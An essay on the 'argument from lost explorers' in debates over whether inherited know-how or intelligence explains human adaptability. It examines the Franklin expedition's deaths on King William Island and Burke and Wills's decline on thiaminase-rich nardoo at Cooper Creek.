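# Lost European explorers as evidence that intelligence cannot replace local know-how

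## The argument from lost explorers and what it claims

Humans live in a wider range of places than any other land vertebrate, and researchers who study human evolution disagree about what made this possible. The argument from lost explorers is part of this debate. Its proponents point to European expeditions, the best known from the nineteenth century, whose members starved in places where local people had raised families for centuries. They infer that intelligence alone does not equip people to live somewhere unfamiliar. In their view, the explorers lacked know-how, the practical skill and information needed to live in a particular place, such as how to hunt seals through ice or make a toxic seed safe to eat.

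Humans spread quickly from Africa. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) dates their departure to between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago. They reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and by 5,000 years ago they occupied almost every land habitat except Antarctica and some islands in Oceania. The people who left Africa were tropical foragers. On the steppe of northern Eurasia they faced temperatures of −20 °C for months at a time, prey they had never seen and few edible plants.

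Other animals adapt to such conditions largely through genetic change, but Boyd and colleagues think local genetic changes played only a small part in human adaptation. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who is on the other side of the dispute, agrees. In *The Cognitive Niche*, Pinker (2010) allows that changes in body shape and skin pigmentation may have helped the Inuit to colonise high latitudes, but says the Inuit depended far more on parkas, kayaks and harpoons. Both sides therefore accept that people adapted mainly through tools and techniques, but they disagree about where these came from.

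### Two explanations of human success

John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed the term "cognitive niche" in 1987. Pinker's version of the idea starts from the fact that almost everything an animal eats, except fruit, is part of another organism that has evolved defences against being eaten. Prey animals run or hide, and plants make poisons. A predator usually overcomes these defences by evolving better weapons or a liver that can break down the poison, which takes many generations. Humans can overcome them within their own lifetimes by reasoning about cause and effect. They devise a trap or a way to remove the poison, try it, and correct it, while the plants and animals they eat can respond only by evolving. This method works in any ecosystem because it does not depend on a particular climate or food source.

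The cognitive niche hypothesis is the view that humans spread worldwide mainly because individuals can reason out solutions to new problems. Cosmides and Tooby (2001), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, call this ability improvisational intelligence and distinguish it from dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems. A desert ant uses dedicated intelligence when it wanders far in search of food and then walks home in a straight line. Cosmides and Tooby attribute a very large proportion of human thought and action to dedicated programs. They hold that humans also have improvisational intelligence, though they regard its evolution as a profound puzzle.

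Boyd and colleagues instead propose the cultural niche hypothesis, which holds that humans spread worldwide mainly because they inherit know-how from others and add to it. The hypothesis relies on the concepts of social learning and cumulative culture. Social learning is acquiring behaviour or information from others rather than through one's own trial or reasoning, and many animals do some of it. Cumulative culture is know-how that people build up over generations until no individual could invent it in a lifetime. Boyd and colleagues find no convincing example of cumulative culture in any other species.

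Cumulative culture can produce good designs without much insight on anyone's part. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, imagine a young hunter who wants to know how long to make his arrows. He copies the average length of the arrows used by the three most successful hunters in his community. If everyone learns this way and some length is best, then under many conditions the community's arrows drift towards that length over time, although nobody has thought about aerodynamics.

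The writers who stress reasoning in this dispute also give culture a role. Pinker says that people acquire their tools both by individual discovery and by learning from others. One of his examples is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters smoked out a burrow by an established method but failed to find the animal. They then located it when one man pushed a knotted vine down the hole and twirled it so that the others could hear where it lay. In Pinker's account, the men inherited some of their reasoning from earlier generations and improvised some on the spot. Tooby and Cosmides, writing with Clark Barrett in 2007, argued that culture lets one person do the work of making a discovery and everyone else acquire it with little effort.

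Boyd and colleagues reply that the ease of copying cannot by itself explain the success of the species. Their argument goes back to a mathematical model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers. Suppose that the right behaviour for current conditions is worth *b*, and that a person who works it out alone loses *c* in doing so, for a net gain of *b* − *c*. A person who copies loses nothing but gets the right behaviour only with probability *q*, because conditions may have changed since anyone last checked. The copier's expected gain is *qb*. While copiers are rare, *q* is close to 1 and copying brings the larger gain, so it spreads. More people then copy from other copiers, their information is more likely to be out of date, and *q* falls. The process stops when *qb* = *b* − *c*. Everyone then gains *b* − *c*, the same as if no one had ever copied.

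Social learning must therefore do more than save effort if it is to make a population better adapted. Boyd and colleagues describe several ways it could. People can work things out for themselves when the evidence is clear and copy others when it is not. They can also inherit a reasonably good bow, improve it slightly, and pass the better bow on. This is much easier than designing a bow from nothing. And they can copy whoever does best, as in the arrow example.

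The two hypotheses also have different implications for causal understanding, which means knowing why a technique works and not just how to carry it out. If techniques come from individual reasoning, at least some users should understand them and pass that understanding on. If techniques accumulate by selective copying, users may have no idea why a given step is there.

### How the explorers entered the debate

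Lost expeditions appeared in this literature before the argument had a name. *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (2003), a survey of the field by Henrich and McElreath, opens with Robert Burke and William Wills, who crossed Australia from south to north and died at Cooper Creek on the way back. Henrich and McElreath wrote that the men had big brains, camels, specialised equipment, training, and seven months in the country before their supplies ran out. They argued that neither evolved mental modules nor any general capacity for weighing costs and benefits gave the men the knowledge to detoxify the local seeds or make a fishing net. They concluded that humans rely heavily on social learning.

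Boyd and colleagues named the argument eight years later. They first ask the reader to imagine being marooned on a beach on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in November. Winter months there average between −25 °C and −35 °C. The Inuit of the region wore five layers of footwear, stitched with sinew thread through needle holes narrower than the thread. With no trees for fuel, they burned seal fat in lamps carved from soapstone. To catch a seal, a hunter had to find a breathing hole under the snow, smell it to check that an animal still used it, probe its shape with a curved piece of antler, cover most of it again, and tether a scrap of down over the remaining gap. Then he waited motionless, sometimes for hours, until the down moved and he could strike. Boyd and colleagues reason that if intelligence alone let humans adapt to new habitats, a clever newcomer should be able to work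 all of this out unaided, and they doubt that any reader could.

Boyd and colleagues support that doubt with what they call "the lost European explorer experiment." They treat it as a natural experiment, a comparison that arises without a researcher assigning the conditions. Their main case is Sir John Franklin's expedition, whose men all died after ice trapped their ships off King William Island, in the heart of Netsilik Inuit territory. They also cite a different kind of natural experiment, in which isolated populations lost useful tools. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, for instance, went without kayaks and bows for about forty years after an epidemic apparently killed the older people who knew how to make them. The survivors remembered that these tools had existed but could not recreate them.

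Henrich devoted the third chapter of his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) to these stories. In the same year, Chudek and colleagues presented the argument as a bet. They imagine leaving the reader and nineteen friends without equipment in the Ituri Forest in central Africa, along with twenty capuchin monkeys from Costa Rica, and counting the survivors after six months. They bet on the monkeys, and add that stranded Europeans have already gone through the human half of this experiment many times.

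The blogger Scott Alexander brought the argument to a much larger public in June 2019 with *Book Review*, published on Slate Star Codex. He stresses that the expeditions consisted of strong young men, often selected for education and intelligence, with no children or elderly people to support. He also reduces the inference to one step: if some clever Inuit had reasoned out how to live in the Arctic, clever Europeans should have been able to do the same. *Lost explorers*, a later lesson from the OpenEvo project at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, uses the stories to show students why cultural knowledge matters for survival.

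### The premises

Boyd and colleagues do not number their steps, but the argument divides naturally into five premises and a conclusion.

1. The explorers were as intelligent as the local people.
2. They were strongly motivated to survive, and they were well equipped.
3. They had time to learn.
4. The place could support them.
5. They died because they lacked local know-how.

Therefore, intelligence alone is not enough for people to live in an unfamiliar habitat.

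Most of these steps rule out other explanations of the deaths. If Franklin's men had been less intelligent than the Netsilik, their deaths would suggest that intelligence matters, so Boyd and colleagues state that the two groups had the same improvisational intelligence. Carelessness or poor supplies could also explain the deaths, so Boyd and colleagues mention that the expedition had three years of food, a select crew and the best equipment in the history of British polar exploration. Finally, the Netsilik had lived on King William Island for almost a millennium, which shows that the island was not too barren to support people.

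Boyd has stated the premise about time in two ways. The 2011 paper says stranded explorers had "ample learning time", but in *Culture*, a post for the Leakey Foundation, Boyd writes that two years was not enough for the Franklin expedition to acquire the necessary local knowledge. The statements are compatible if "ample" means long enough for capable people to work out how to live there, assuming that humans ordinarily do this by their own reasoning. An outsider would need longer to reinvent know-how that took many generations to build up.

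The fifth premise is a claim about why particular men died, and its truth depends on the record of each expedition, whereas the other premises establish that the comparison between explorers and locals is fair.

### Three conclusions of different strength

People who cite the expeditions draw different lessons from them. The most modest is that intelligence is not sufficient for survival in a new habitat. Boyd and colleagues assert this outright, and add that the explorers and the lost tools together rule out the idea that superior cognitive ability alone explains human adaptability. They also grant that "sophisticated, flexible cognition is important too". Pinker could probably accept that intelligence is not sufficient, given how large a role he grants to learning from others.

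A more ambitious conclusion is that inherited know-how explains more of human success than individual intelligence does. This is the cultural niche hypothesis, and its proponents also assert it, sometimes in stronger words. Henrich told CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation where he was a senior fellow, that intelligence alone is neither the whole story nor "the most important part of the story". Chudek and colleagues write that the success of the species is "not due to our intelligence". Henrich (2016) used the heading "It's not our intelligence" for the slide after the explorers in *The Secret of Our Success*, a public lecture with the same title as his book.

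The expeditions alone cannot establish this much. They allow a comparison between people of equal intelligence with and without local know-how, which can show that know-how made a difference but not how much difference intelligence makes. Boyd and colleagues make that part of the case by comparing species. Chimpanzees solve problems that baffle monkeys, and monkeys far outdo opossums, yet none of these animals has a range close to that of humans. They argue that intelligence varies by degrees across species, whereas human cultural learning differs sharply from that of even our closest relatives.

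The strongest conclusion would be that no intelligence, however great, could do without inherited know-how. The published argument comes close to this but does not go that far. Boyd calls it "impossible" for one person to invent the whole Inuit way of life. Chudek and colleagues define cumulative culture as beginning where know-how exceeds anything a lone individual could devise in a lifetime, "regardless of how individually intelligent that person is". In context, these statements are about human beings, though read alone they would cover any mind. Chudek and colleagues go on to say that no individual today, no matter how smart, could recreate the world we live in, and the 2011 paper likewise claims only that "none of us" is nearly smart enough. These claims limit what one human being can do in one lifetime. People who apply the argument to a superhuman AI need the considerably larger claim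 that every possible intelligence is limited in this way.

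## The Franklin expedition on King William Island

Sir John Franklin's expedition is the main case that Boyd and colleagues offer, so it matters how his men died. The Royal Navy sent Franklin in May 1845 to sail through the Northwest Passage, the sea route between the Atlantic and the Pacific along the north coast of America. He had two ships, HMS *Erebus* and HMS *Terror*, and enough stored food for three years. None of the 129 men on the expedition, including Franklin, came back.

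### The record from 1845 to 1848

The expedition spent its first winter in harbour at Beechey Island, where three men died. In September 1846 sea ice trapped both ships in Victoria Strait, off the northwest coast of King William Island. A party crossed to the island the next spring and left a note reading "All well". Franklin died on 11 June 1847. The ice did not break up that summer, so the ships remained trapped for another winter.

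The expedition's last known message, signed by *Erebus* captain James Fitzjames among others, recorded that nine officers and fifteen men had died by April 1848 (*Remains of Second Member of the Franklin Expedition Identified*, Archaeology Magazine, 2024). Captain Francis Crozier led the 105 survivors off the ships on 22 April. *Finding the dead* (Stenton, 2018) describes how they dragged several boats and tons of supplies across 28 km of sea ice to the island. Four days later they set out along the frozen shore for the Back River, 400 km away, hoping to continue to a Hudson's Bay Company trading post.

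Searchers have never found a written account of what followed. Historians reconstruct the march from bones, artefacts and the testimony of Inuit, who came across the first bodies as early as 1849. Stenton lists 35 places, on the island and on the Adelaide Peninsula to the south, where people have reported remains of Franklin's men. He thinks the evidence for about a third of these attributions is inadequate. People believed for more than a century that one skeleton was a sailor's, until researchers examined it in 1981 and found it was Inuit.

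Researchers have now used DNA to match six of the dead with living relatives, according to the University of Waterloo's *DNA matches identify four more sailors from Franklin expedition*. Five served on the *Erebus*. The sixth, Harry Peglar of the *Terror*, lay 130 km from the bay where the three *Erebus* men in the latest group of matches died.

### What a Netsilik winter required

The Netsilik spent their winters on the frozen sea. Boyd and colleagues describe how they lived there, drawing on ethnographies of the Netsilik and the neighbouring Copper Inuit. Layered boots, seal-fat lamps and long waits at seals' breathing holes were part of a larger set of techniques, most of which were of little use without the others.

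The best winter clothes came from caribou killed in autumn. Caribou hairs contain air, so the fur insulates better than seal or polar bear, and in autumn it has the right thickness. The Netsilik stretched, scraped and moistened each hide and stretched it again until it was pliable. They cut the parka in a bell shape, which held warm air in but let moisture out when the wearer threw back the hood. They trimmed the hood with fur from a wolverine's shoulders, because its uneven length makes frost easier to clear. They sewed with sinew from along the caribou's spine, and boots needed a complicated double stitch to keep water out. A newcomer would find these clothes hard to invent, partly because someone who first feels the need for them in November has already missed the season for the skins and must wait most of a year.

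The Netsilik built shelters from snow blocks, which they cut with a serrated bone knife and stacked into a vault about three metres high over a pit. They slept on platforms and entered through a long tunnel below the level of the main room, with low doors to keep the heat in. They also lined the inside of the walls with skins, which hung from toggles on the outside. The snow behind the skins stayed near freezing while the room warmed to between 10 and 20 °C. Someone who had worked out how to stack the blocks but had not thought of the lining would have had to keep the room cold or let the walls melt.

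Inuit heated their homes with soapstone lamps between 30 cm and a metre long, which burned seal fat in a shallow hollow with a moss wick. They also used the lamps to cook and to melt ice for drinking water. A well-tended lamp gave off no soot. A household that caught no seals in winter therefore lost its heat and drinking water as well as its food.

Seals keep several breathing holes open within their home ranges, so the hunters worked in teams to watch as many holes as they could. They camped where snow covered the ice because it muffled their footsteps. Each carried a harpoon about a metre and a half long, with a head that came off in the seal but stayed attached to a braided sinew line. The hunter held the line until the seal tired. This kind of hunting is hard to learn by trial and error. A man who stands over a hole for hours and catches nothing cannot tell whether the seal had abandoned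 it, whether he made a noise, or whether he was unlucky. He also needs the caribou clothes to stand there that long.

The clothes in turn depended on killing caribou, usually from a distance, which took a powerful bow. Bowyers elsewhere made long bows from dense, springy woods such as yew, but the Inuit had antler, horn and driftwood, mainly spruce. Thickening a bow's limbs adds power but also stress, and a short bow bends more sharply and breaks more easily. The Inuit solved the problem by making their bows thin from front to back, wide near the centre, and curved forward when unstrung, and by lashing a web of sinew along the back, the side that stretches when an archer draws. Archers in central Asia glued their sinew on. Boyd and colleagues suppose that the Inuit lashed theirs because they had no glue that would hold in the damp cold.

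A stranded crew probably could not have learned everything in this account in two winters, but Franklin's men did not need all of it. They had guns and ships to live in, so they could do without bows and snow houses as long as they stayed aboard with food in the hold. The important skill they lacked was seal hunting. In *Too far from shore*, the archaeologists Park and Stenton point out that ringed seals would have been living under the ice near the ships. They add that the Inuit way of hunting them was "quite beyond the capabilities of the British sailors", citing Leopold McClintock, a naval officer whose search party reached the island in 1859.

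### Food near the ships and elsewhere on the island

Boyd and colleagues describe King William Island as "rich in animal resources" and note that the name of its main harbour, Uqsuqtuuq, means "lots of fat". But earlier in the same paper they call the habitat of the Netsilik and their neighbours "harsh and unproductive, even by Arctic standards". Both descriptions can be right if food is concentrated in certain places at certain seasons, in which case the ships' position matters.

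Uqsuqtuuq is the modern settlement of Gjoa Haven, in the southeast of the island. Bimal, in *DNA identifies remains of 4 Franklin expedition members*, places Erebus Bay roughly 100 km to its northwest. At least 22 of the men who left the ships died there, and the ships had been even farther away. Whatever animals gave the harbour its name were out of the crews' reach while they stayed aboard. Some men did come near the harbour at the end. In 1923 Inuit told the Danish explorer Knud Rasmussen about six white men whose bodies hunters had found in a boat on the mainland, almost opposite it.

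The crews had little to shoot on the open ice apart from an occasional polar bear. Park and Stenton regard this lack of game as the main difference between Franklin's expedition and others like it. The Navy normally wintered its Arctic ships close to land, and had ordered Franklin to find "a sheltered and safe harbour". Crews in harbour hunted and fished from autumn to spring, under rules that rewarded the hunters and shared the meat among everyone. Some crews brought in thousands of pounds. Remains of hunting camps at Beechey Island show that Franklin's men did the same in their first winter. From September 1846 they were at least 20 km from the nearest coast. They could not safely cross the pack until it had frozen solid, and by then the days were short and the land animals scarce or gone. Archaeologists have surveyed the northwest coast of the island extensively and found only one campsite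 from the expedition. Park and Stenton estimate that by April 1848 the crews had gone about 21 months without much fresh food.

Comparison with other crews weakens the simplest version of the argument from lost explorers. Six other Royal Navy expeditions overwintered in the Arctic between 1819 and 1855, using the same basic technology and British methods. On average they lost 1.67 per cent of their men each year, not much more than the 1.38 per cent lost annually across the whole Navy in the 1830s, and the worst of the six lost 2.97 per cent. At those rates Franklin could have expected five to seven deaths in three years. Three of his men died in the first year, apparently few or none in the second, and 21 in the third, about one in six of those still alive. If Franklin's men died because they could not live like Inuit, something must explain why that inability was fatal on his expedition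 and not on the others.

The Netsilik may also have seldom used the coast where the survivors landed, though the evidence is indirect. In 1859, McClintock's party found large quantities of equipment still lying at the survivors' first camp, and a boat with two skeletons at Erebus Bay. Inuit seem to have visited that boat and another nearby only around 1861, when they took both apart. Their wood came from driftwood, so they would hardly have left two boats on the shore for thirteen years if they had been passing regularly. However, Inuit had found a large tent camp further along the route, at Terror Bay, by about 1849.

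Even where the Netsilik did hunt, they sometimes starved. Rasmussen recorded their accounts of famines in which some people survived by eating the dead. Local know-how made it possible to live on King William Island, but a bad season could still starve people who had every technique that Franklin's men lacked. The Netsilik had lasted there for centuries, so the island could support people who used it as they did. This does not show that the northwest coast could have fed 105 sick men in April.

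### Whether the men could have learned

The historian Cavell (2009), in *Going native in the north*, concludes that British culture attached no stigma to adopting Inuit ways in times of need. No detailed records of the Franklin expedition survive, so there is no direct evidence of what its members thought or did about Inuit methods. Cavell therefore studied the British newspapers and periodicals that covered the search for Franklin between 1848 and 1859. Especially in the early 1850s, the great majority of periodical writers believed that the missing men had adopted Inuit ways to survive. This counts against a popular explanation of the disaster, that Franklin's men were too proud to live like Inuit. If that explanation were true, the case would show little about the limits of intelligence, because the men would have turned down the help that could have saved them.

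It was easier for journalists in London to approve of eating raw seal than for sailors on the ice to do it. Still, Cavell's evidence makes simple prejudice a less likely explanation, which helps Boyd and colleagues, whose argument depends on the men having tried to adapt. It also shows that the journalists assumed Englishmen could easily live as Inuit did, at a time when all of Franklin's men were probably already dead.

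A bigger problem is that Boyd and colleagues give the men two years to use their intelligence, but the men spent nineteen months of that time on ships well out from the coast. For the first half of those nineteen months, they had reason to think that they would soon sail away. In the spring of 1847 they reported that all was well, and they were probably waiting for the summer thaw. People with a full hold who expect to leave in July do not usually reinvent their way of life. Park and Stenton think that the whole company was probably dead less than three and a half years after leaving Britain, which would give the survivors about half a year on land at most. The men therefore had only months to use their intelligence once they knew that they had to live off the country or die.

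Franklin's men also had little chance to learn from the Netsilik. John Rae, a surgeon and explorer with the Hudson's Bay Company, brought home the first Inuit accounts in 1854. His informants, who had heard the story from others, described about forty white men, most of them thin, hauling a boat southward. None of the men spoke the language well enough to be understood, but they explained by signs that they were going where they expected to find deer to shoot, and they bought a small seal. Rae also heard that someone had noticed gunshots and fresh goose bones near where a party had died. Stenton quotes further testimony that the American explorer Charles Francis Hall collected in the 1860s. One informant, In-nook-poo-zhe-jook, told Hall that other Inuit had met a leader they called Aglooka, and had seen a very tall man whose lower gums were in a terrible state.

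In these accounts the men hunt with guns and trade for meat, as hungry people willing to accept help would. No one in them asks for lessons in sealing, and no Inuit offer any. A family that could spare one seal could not have fed dozens of strangers long enough to teach them. Rae and Hall heard the testimony second-hand and years later, so its details may be unreliable.

### What killed them

As Park and Stenton point out, any explanation of the deaths has to account for two years of roughly normal mortality followed by a third year that was far worse than anything on comparable expeditions.

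Lead poisoning became the best-known explanation in the 1980s, when the anthropologist Owen Beattie and colleagues found high levels of lead in the crew's remains, with isotopes resembling those of the lead in the expedition's food tins. Artificial Wasteland's *Compared With Whom*, an analysis on a data website, examines a small sample of nine Franklin bones from a single site. They hold about twenty times as much lead as the bones of nineteenth-century Inuit, but only about a quarter more than those of 23 men from the Royal Navy's hospital burial ground in Antigua. Of all the possible groups of nine drawn from these 32 men, 18.5 per cent carry at least as much lead as the Franklin nine, so the gap between the two sets of sailors could easily be chance. Published research has also found that the lead in Franklin's sailors did not rise as the expedition went on. Drawing on that research, Park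 and Stenton rule out lead as a primary cause.

Boyd and colleagues name starvation and scurvy, which results from a lack of vitamin C, as the causes of death. The Navy's Arctic ships carried lemon juice to prevent scurvy, and the other expeditions lost very few men to it. Park and Stenton infer that the juice was adequate, at least together with the vitamin C in fresh game, but Franklin's crews had only the juice. The tall man's diseased gums sound like scurvy, and it may well have taken hold during the march, but the evidence that it caused the deaths aboard ship is weaker.

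Researchers have also proposed botulism, tuberculosis and zinc deficiency. In one version of the tuberculosis theory, the infection destroyed the men's adrenal glands and gave them Addison's disease, which causes severe weakness and weight loss. Park and Stenton reject tuberculosis and botulism because neither fits the pattern of two ordinary years followed by a terrible one. The evidence for zinc deficiency comes from the nails of John Hartnell, one of three men who died in the first winter. He died in January 1846, so his nails are of little use for explaining what happened to the others two years later.

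Park and Stenton themselves suggest beriberi, a disease caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1). It begins with weakness and pain in the legs, which can make walking difficult or impossible. Thiamine breaks down quickly in storage, so food that was sound in 1845 may have contained very little of it two years later. Nobody had yet discovered thiamine, and the ships carried nothing to replace it. Early in the twentieth century, poor fishing families in Newfoundland lived through the winter on tea, white flour, salt meat and salt fish, and by late spring many had beriberi. Between 11 and 20 people a year died of it, and most of the rest recovered by early summer, when they had fresh food again. Franklin's crews could have fared much worse after 21 months on such a diet.

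The thiamine-deficiency theory explains the timing better than its rivals do, and would account for the many bodies near the ships. At least 25 of the 105 men died within 100 km of them. Archaeologists have recovered more than 500 bones from at least 21 men at Erebus Bay. Some of these men may have been unable to walk further, with companions too weak to haul them. The evidence for the theory is circumstantial, however. Park and Stenton argue from dates, diet and the Newfoundland parallel, and report no measurement from the remains that would show a lack of thiamine.

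Many of the men were undoubtedly starving by the end. In 1981 archaeologists found three cut marks on the thigh bone of a man in his early twenties on the south coast of the island, the first physical sign of the cannibalism that Inuit had described. Smithsonian Magazine's *This Franklin Expedition Officer Died in the Arctic* reports that Stenton and two colleagues have since identified a jawbone with similar marks as that of Captain Fitzjames. The remains of the four sailors identified later show no such marks. Cannibalism resulted from the disaster and does not explain it, but it shows that the men were motivated to survive, which is one of the argument's premises.

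The argument from lost explorers holds only if the explorers died because they lacked local know-how, and some causes of death fit that explanation better than others.

| Cause | Missing local know-how? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ships frozen in far from shore | Mostly no | Standard British practice was already to winter in a harbour |
| Poor diet aboard ship | Partly | The crews could not hunt the seals around them, but from a harbour they could have shot other game |
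| Lead | No | Navy men elsewhere carried similar amounts |
| Tuberculosis | No | Skill in hunting does not prevent infection on a crowded ship |
| Starvation on the march | Partly | They could not live off the coast, but they were also ill, numerous and there in a lean season |

The first row is the most awkward for Boyd and colleagues' argument. Nobody knows why Franklin let his ships freeze in where they did. Several scholars suspect that he gambled on crossing the strait before the autumn freeze, perhaps trusting his steam engines. If they are right, the disaster began when a commander with the right instructions made a bad decision, and knowing how to build a snow house would not have changed that decision.

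The argument is strongest in the second row. For nineteen months, well over a hundred capable men lived above a supply of fresh meat that any Netsilik hunter could have reached. No surviving evidence shows that they learned to catch it, though the lost records might. The men had no way of knowing that their stored food was inadequate, but the Netsilik did not know about thiamine either. The Netsilik avoided beriberi because they ate fresh meat all winter, which they could get using methods passed down from earlier generations.

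The British crews who survived too kept healthy without knowing about vitamins, by following inherited naval routines for harbours, hunting parties and lemon juice. Franklin's men got into trouble when they could no longer follow most of those routines, and they did not improvise a replacement. This supports the general idea that people depend on know-how they did not invent. It gives less support to the narrower claim that outsiders die for lack of local know-how, since a British crew in a harbour did well enough with its own.

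### A party of 105

The sailors also arrived in a larger group than the Netsilik, who lived in small groups and moved with the food. The Netsilik hunted seals from the sea ice in winter, speared Arctic char in high summer and hunted caribou later in the summer and in autumn. Crozier brought 105 men ashore together in April. They had guns and plenty of ammunition, but Park and Stenton think that there was little to shoot at that time of year. If each man ate only a pound of meat a day, too little for someone hauling a boat through the cold, the party would have finished 3,000 pounds in about four weeks. Some British crews took roughly that much from autumn to spring to supplement full stores. A critic can fairly object that 105 expert hunters might have starved on that coast too, in which case we can learn nothing about expertise from the deaths.

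Defenders of the argument can best reply that the party did not have to stay together. Ten groups of ten, each in a different place, would have put far less strain on the game than one group of a hundred. The Netsilik lived in small groups for much the same reason, so spreading out was part of local practice, as was knowing where each group should go and in which month. On this view, the party's size was one more thing the sailors did not know how to handle, rather than a separate explanation for the deaths. This reply has some force, but a naval officer could have thought of dividing his men without help from the Inuit, and dividing them would have helped little without the skill to feed even ten people.

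The survivors seem to have split up, and Smithsonian Magazine reports a suggestion that each group tried a different way to survive. The locations of the bodies are consistent with a split. Inuit described about thirty bodies at the Terror Bay camp. Other finds were smaller, with about ten men at Starvation Cove on the mainland, six in the boat opposite Uqsuqtuuq, and five on an island off the south coast, who had an unopened tin of meat with them. Some of these groups may have formed by choice, and others may be the men who could go no further.

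Small groups died as well as large ones, so group size alone cannot explain the deaths. Amundsen later wintered at Uqsuqtuuq with a small crew, learned from the Netsilik and survived, but this does not show that know-how made the difference, because his men were healthy when they began learning. By the time Franklin's men scattered along the coast, they had been short of fresh food for most of two years, and many could probably no longer walk far enough to hunt, whatever they knew.

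## Burke and Wills at Cooper Creek

The expedition of Robert O'Hara Burke and William John Wills, which opens Henrich and McElreath's survey, allows a closer test of the argument than Franklin's does. Almost no writing survives from the last year of Franklin's crews, and they seldom met the Netsilik. Burke, Wills and their companion John King spent their last weeks together near the camps of the Yandruwandha, the people of Cooper Creek in Australia's dry interior. They had food, and Wills recorded what they ate and how they felt. Burke and Wills died there, but King survived.

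Wills's cousin Harry, Lieutenant Henry Le Vesconte of HMS *Erebus*, had died on Franklin's expedition. In his last letter to his father, Wills called his own position more provoking than Harry's, but probably less disagreeable. His father later published the letter in *A Successful Exploration of Australia from Melbourne to the Gulf of Carpentaria*.

### Across the continent and back

The colony of Victoria sent Burke to cross Australia from south to north in 1860. *The Explorers of Australia and their life-work* (Favenc, 1908) puts the final cost, including the relief parties, at £57,000. It describes Burke as a former Austrian army officer and police inspector with no training for exploration. Wills was a surveyor who had worked at the Melbourne Observatory. They had camels from India, and King told a commission of inquiry that they had "any amount of stores" (*Minutes of Evidence*, Burke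 & Wills Web).

Burke left most of the expedition's supplies behind when he went ahead of the main party to Cooper Creek, where he arrived on 11 November 1860. He grew tired of waiting for William Wright to bring up the remaining men and supplies, and on 16 December he set out for the Gulf of Carpentaria with Wills, King, Charles Gray, six camels, a horse and about twelve weeks' food. King said the animals could have carried more. William Brahe and three other men stayed at a depot on the creek. Favenc says Burke told them to wait three months.

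The four travellers reached tidal water near the Gulf in February 1861 and turned back on the 13th without seeing the open sea. Food was already short, and for a month each man's daily ration was a quarter of a pound of flour, ten sticks of dried meat and as much boiled portulac, a leafy plant, as he could gather. Gray died in mid-April, and the others stopped for a day to bury him.

Burke, Wills and King rode into the depot at about 7:30 p.m. on 21 April. Brahe had left that day and was only fourteen miles away. King told the inquiry that they would have caught him if they had not stopped for the burial. They dug beside a marked tree and found a letter from Brahe, about 50 lb each of flour, oatmeal and sugar, and some rice and dried meat. Brahe wrote that all but one of his men were well and that his animals were fit, so Burke thought it useless to chase them with two exhausted camels. Wills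 and King wanted to return by their old track. Burke preferred to head for a cattle station near Mount Hopeless in South Australia, which he believed was within 150 miles, and they gave in.

Before leaving, Burke's party put a note in the hole and covered it so carefully that it looked untouched. They made no new mark on the tree. Brahe and Wright came back to check while the party was further down the creek, saw no sign of anyone's return, and rode away.

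They tried twice to reach Mount Hopeless and failed both times. On the first attempt one camel sank in a bog and the other collapsed, and the channels they were following ran out into dry plains. On the second they walked for days without finding water and turned back 45 miles from the creek, by Wills's reckoning. In *Narrative of John King*, his account to the relief party, King thought a few days' rain would have got them through.

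### Six weeks on nardoo

The Yandruwandha fed the three men from early May. In *Journal of a trip from Cooper's Creek towards Adelaide*, Wills records that they gave the explorers fish and cake on 2 May and received fish-hooks and sugar in return. On 7 May they brought fish and a bread called nardoo until the men could eat no more.

Nardoo is a fern with clover-like leaves that grows on ground that floods. Its "seeds", as the explorers called them, are sporocarps, hard cases that hold the spores. On 10 May Wills looked for the plant and could not find "a single tree of it", so he evidently had the wrong idea of what it looked like. Burke and King went to ask the Yandruwandha about it, but the Yandruwandha had moved camp. A week later, King noticed what he took for clover, looked closer and saw the sporocarps. Wills wrote that they could now support themselves on the creek, even if they had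 to wait there for help.

They gathered nardoo for themselves from then until the end of June, about six weeks. At first they mixed it with flour and ate it alongside dried camel meat and gifts of fish. Wills's diary shows how their strength failed as the other food ran out.

| Date in 1861 | Food | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 28–31 May | Nardoo porridge, mussels, a fish, some portulac | Wills has painful constipation and feels very weak |
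| 6–7 June | Nardoo and plenty of Yandruwandha fish | All three are very weak; Wills can barely walk with a 30 lb load |
| 12–14 June | Mostly nardoo | Wills's legs are weaker; Burke and King become unsteady |
| 15 June | Wills decides to eat less nardoo and chew tobacco | Burke is weakening and Wills is no stronger |
| 20 June | Nardoo alone, 4–5 lb a day among three men | Wills is exhausted; King is holding out best |
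| 22 June | Nardoo | Wills cannot stand |
| About 28 June | Nardoo, which Wills still eats with relish | His pulse is 48 and his limbs are nearly skin and bone |

The three men shared four to five pounds of nardoo a day, or between 600 and 760 grams each. In his last entry, Wills wrote that starving on nardoo was "by no means very unpleasant" apart from the weakness, because it satisfied his appetite.

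At Wills's urging, Burke and King left him with food, water and firewood and went up the creek to look for the Yandruwandha. Burke was too weak to go on by the second day and died the next morning. When King returned some days later, Wills was dead too. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* puts both deaths within a week of the men making their own nardoo cakes. The diary describes a much slower decline, which would have made the cause harder to identify.

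### What thiaminase does

For many years people assumed that nardoo simply had little food value. In 1994, Earl and McCleary argued in *Nature* that the men had died of beriberi caused by thiaminase in the nardoo. Thiaminase is an enzyme that destroys thiamine, the vitamin that Park and Stenton think Franklin's crews lacked.

A thiamine molecule has two rings, a pyrimidine and a thiazole, joined by a single carbon atom. Thiaminase cuts the molecule at this link, as *Naturally Occurring Food Toxins* explains, and neither half works as a vitamin. The enzyme comes in two types. Type II uses water to make the cut. Type I, the form in nardoo, replaces the thiazole half with part of another compound, called a cosubstrate, which is usually an amine or a protein containing sulphur. The reaction doesn't use up the enzyme, so a small amount can destroy a lot of thiamine, including thiamine from other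 food eaten at the same meal.

The body uses thiamine to get energy from food. Cells break sugar down into pyruvate and need thiamine to process it further. Without enough thiamine, they run short of ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. A person can therefore have a full stomach and still be short of energy. Besides weakening the legs, beriberi can damage the nerves, enlarge the heart and make it hard to coordinate movement.

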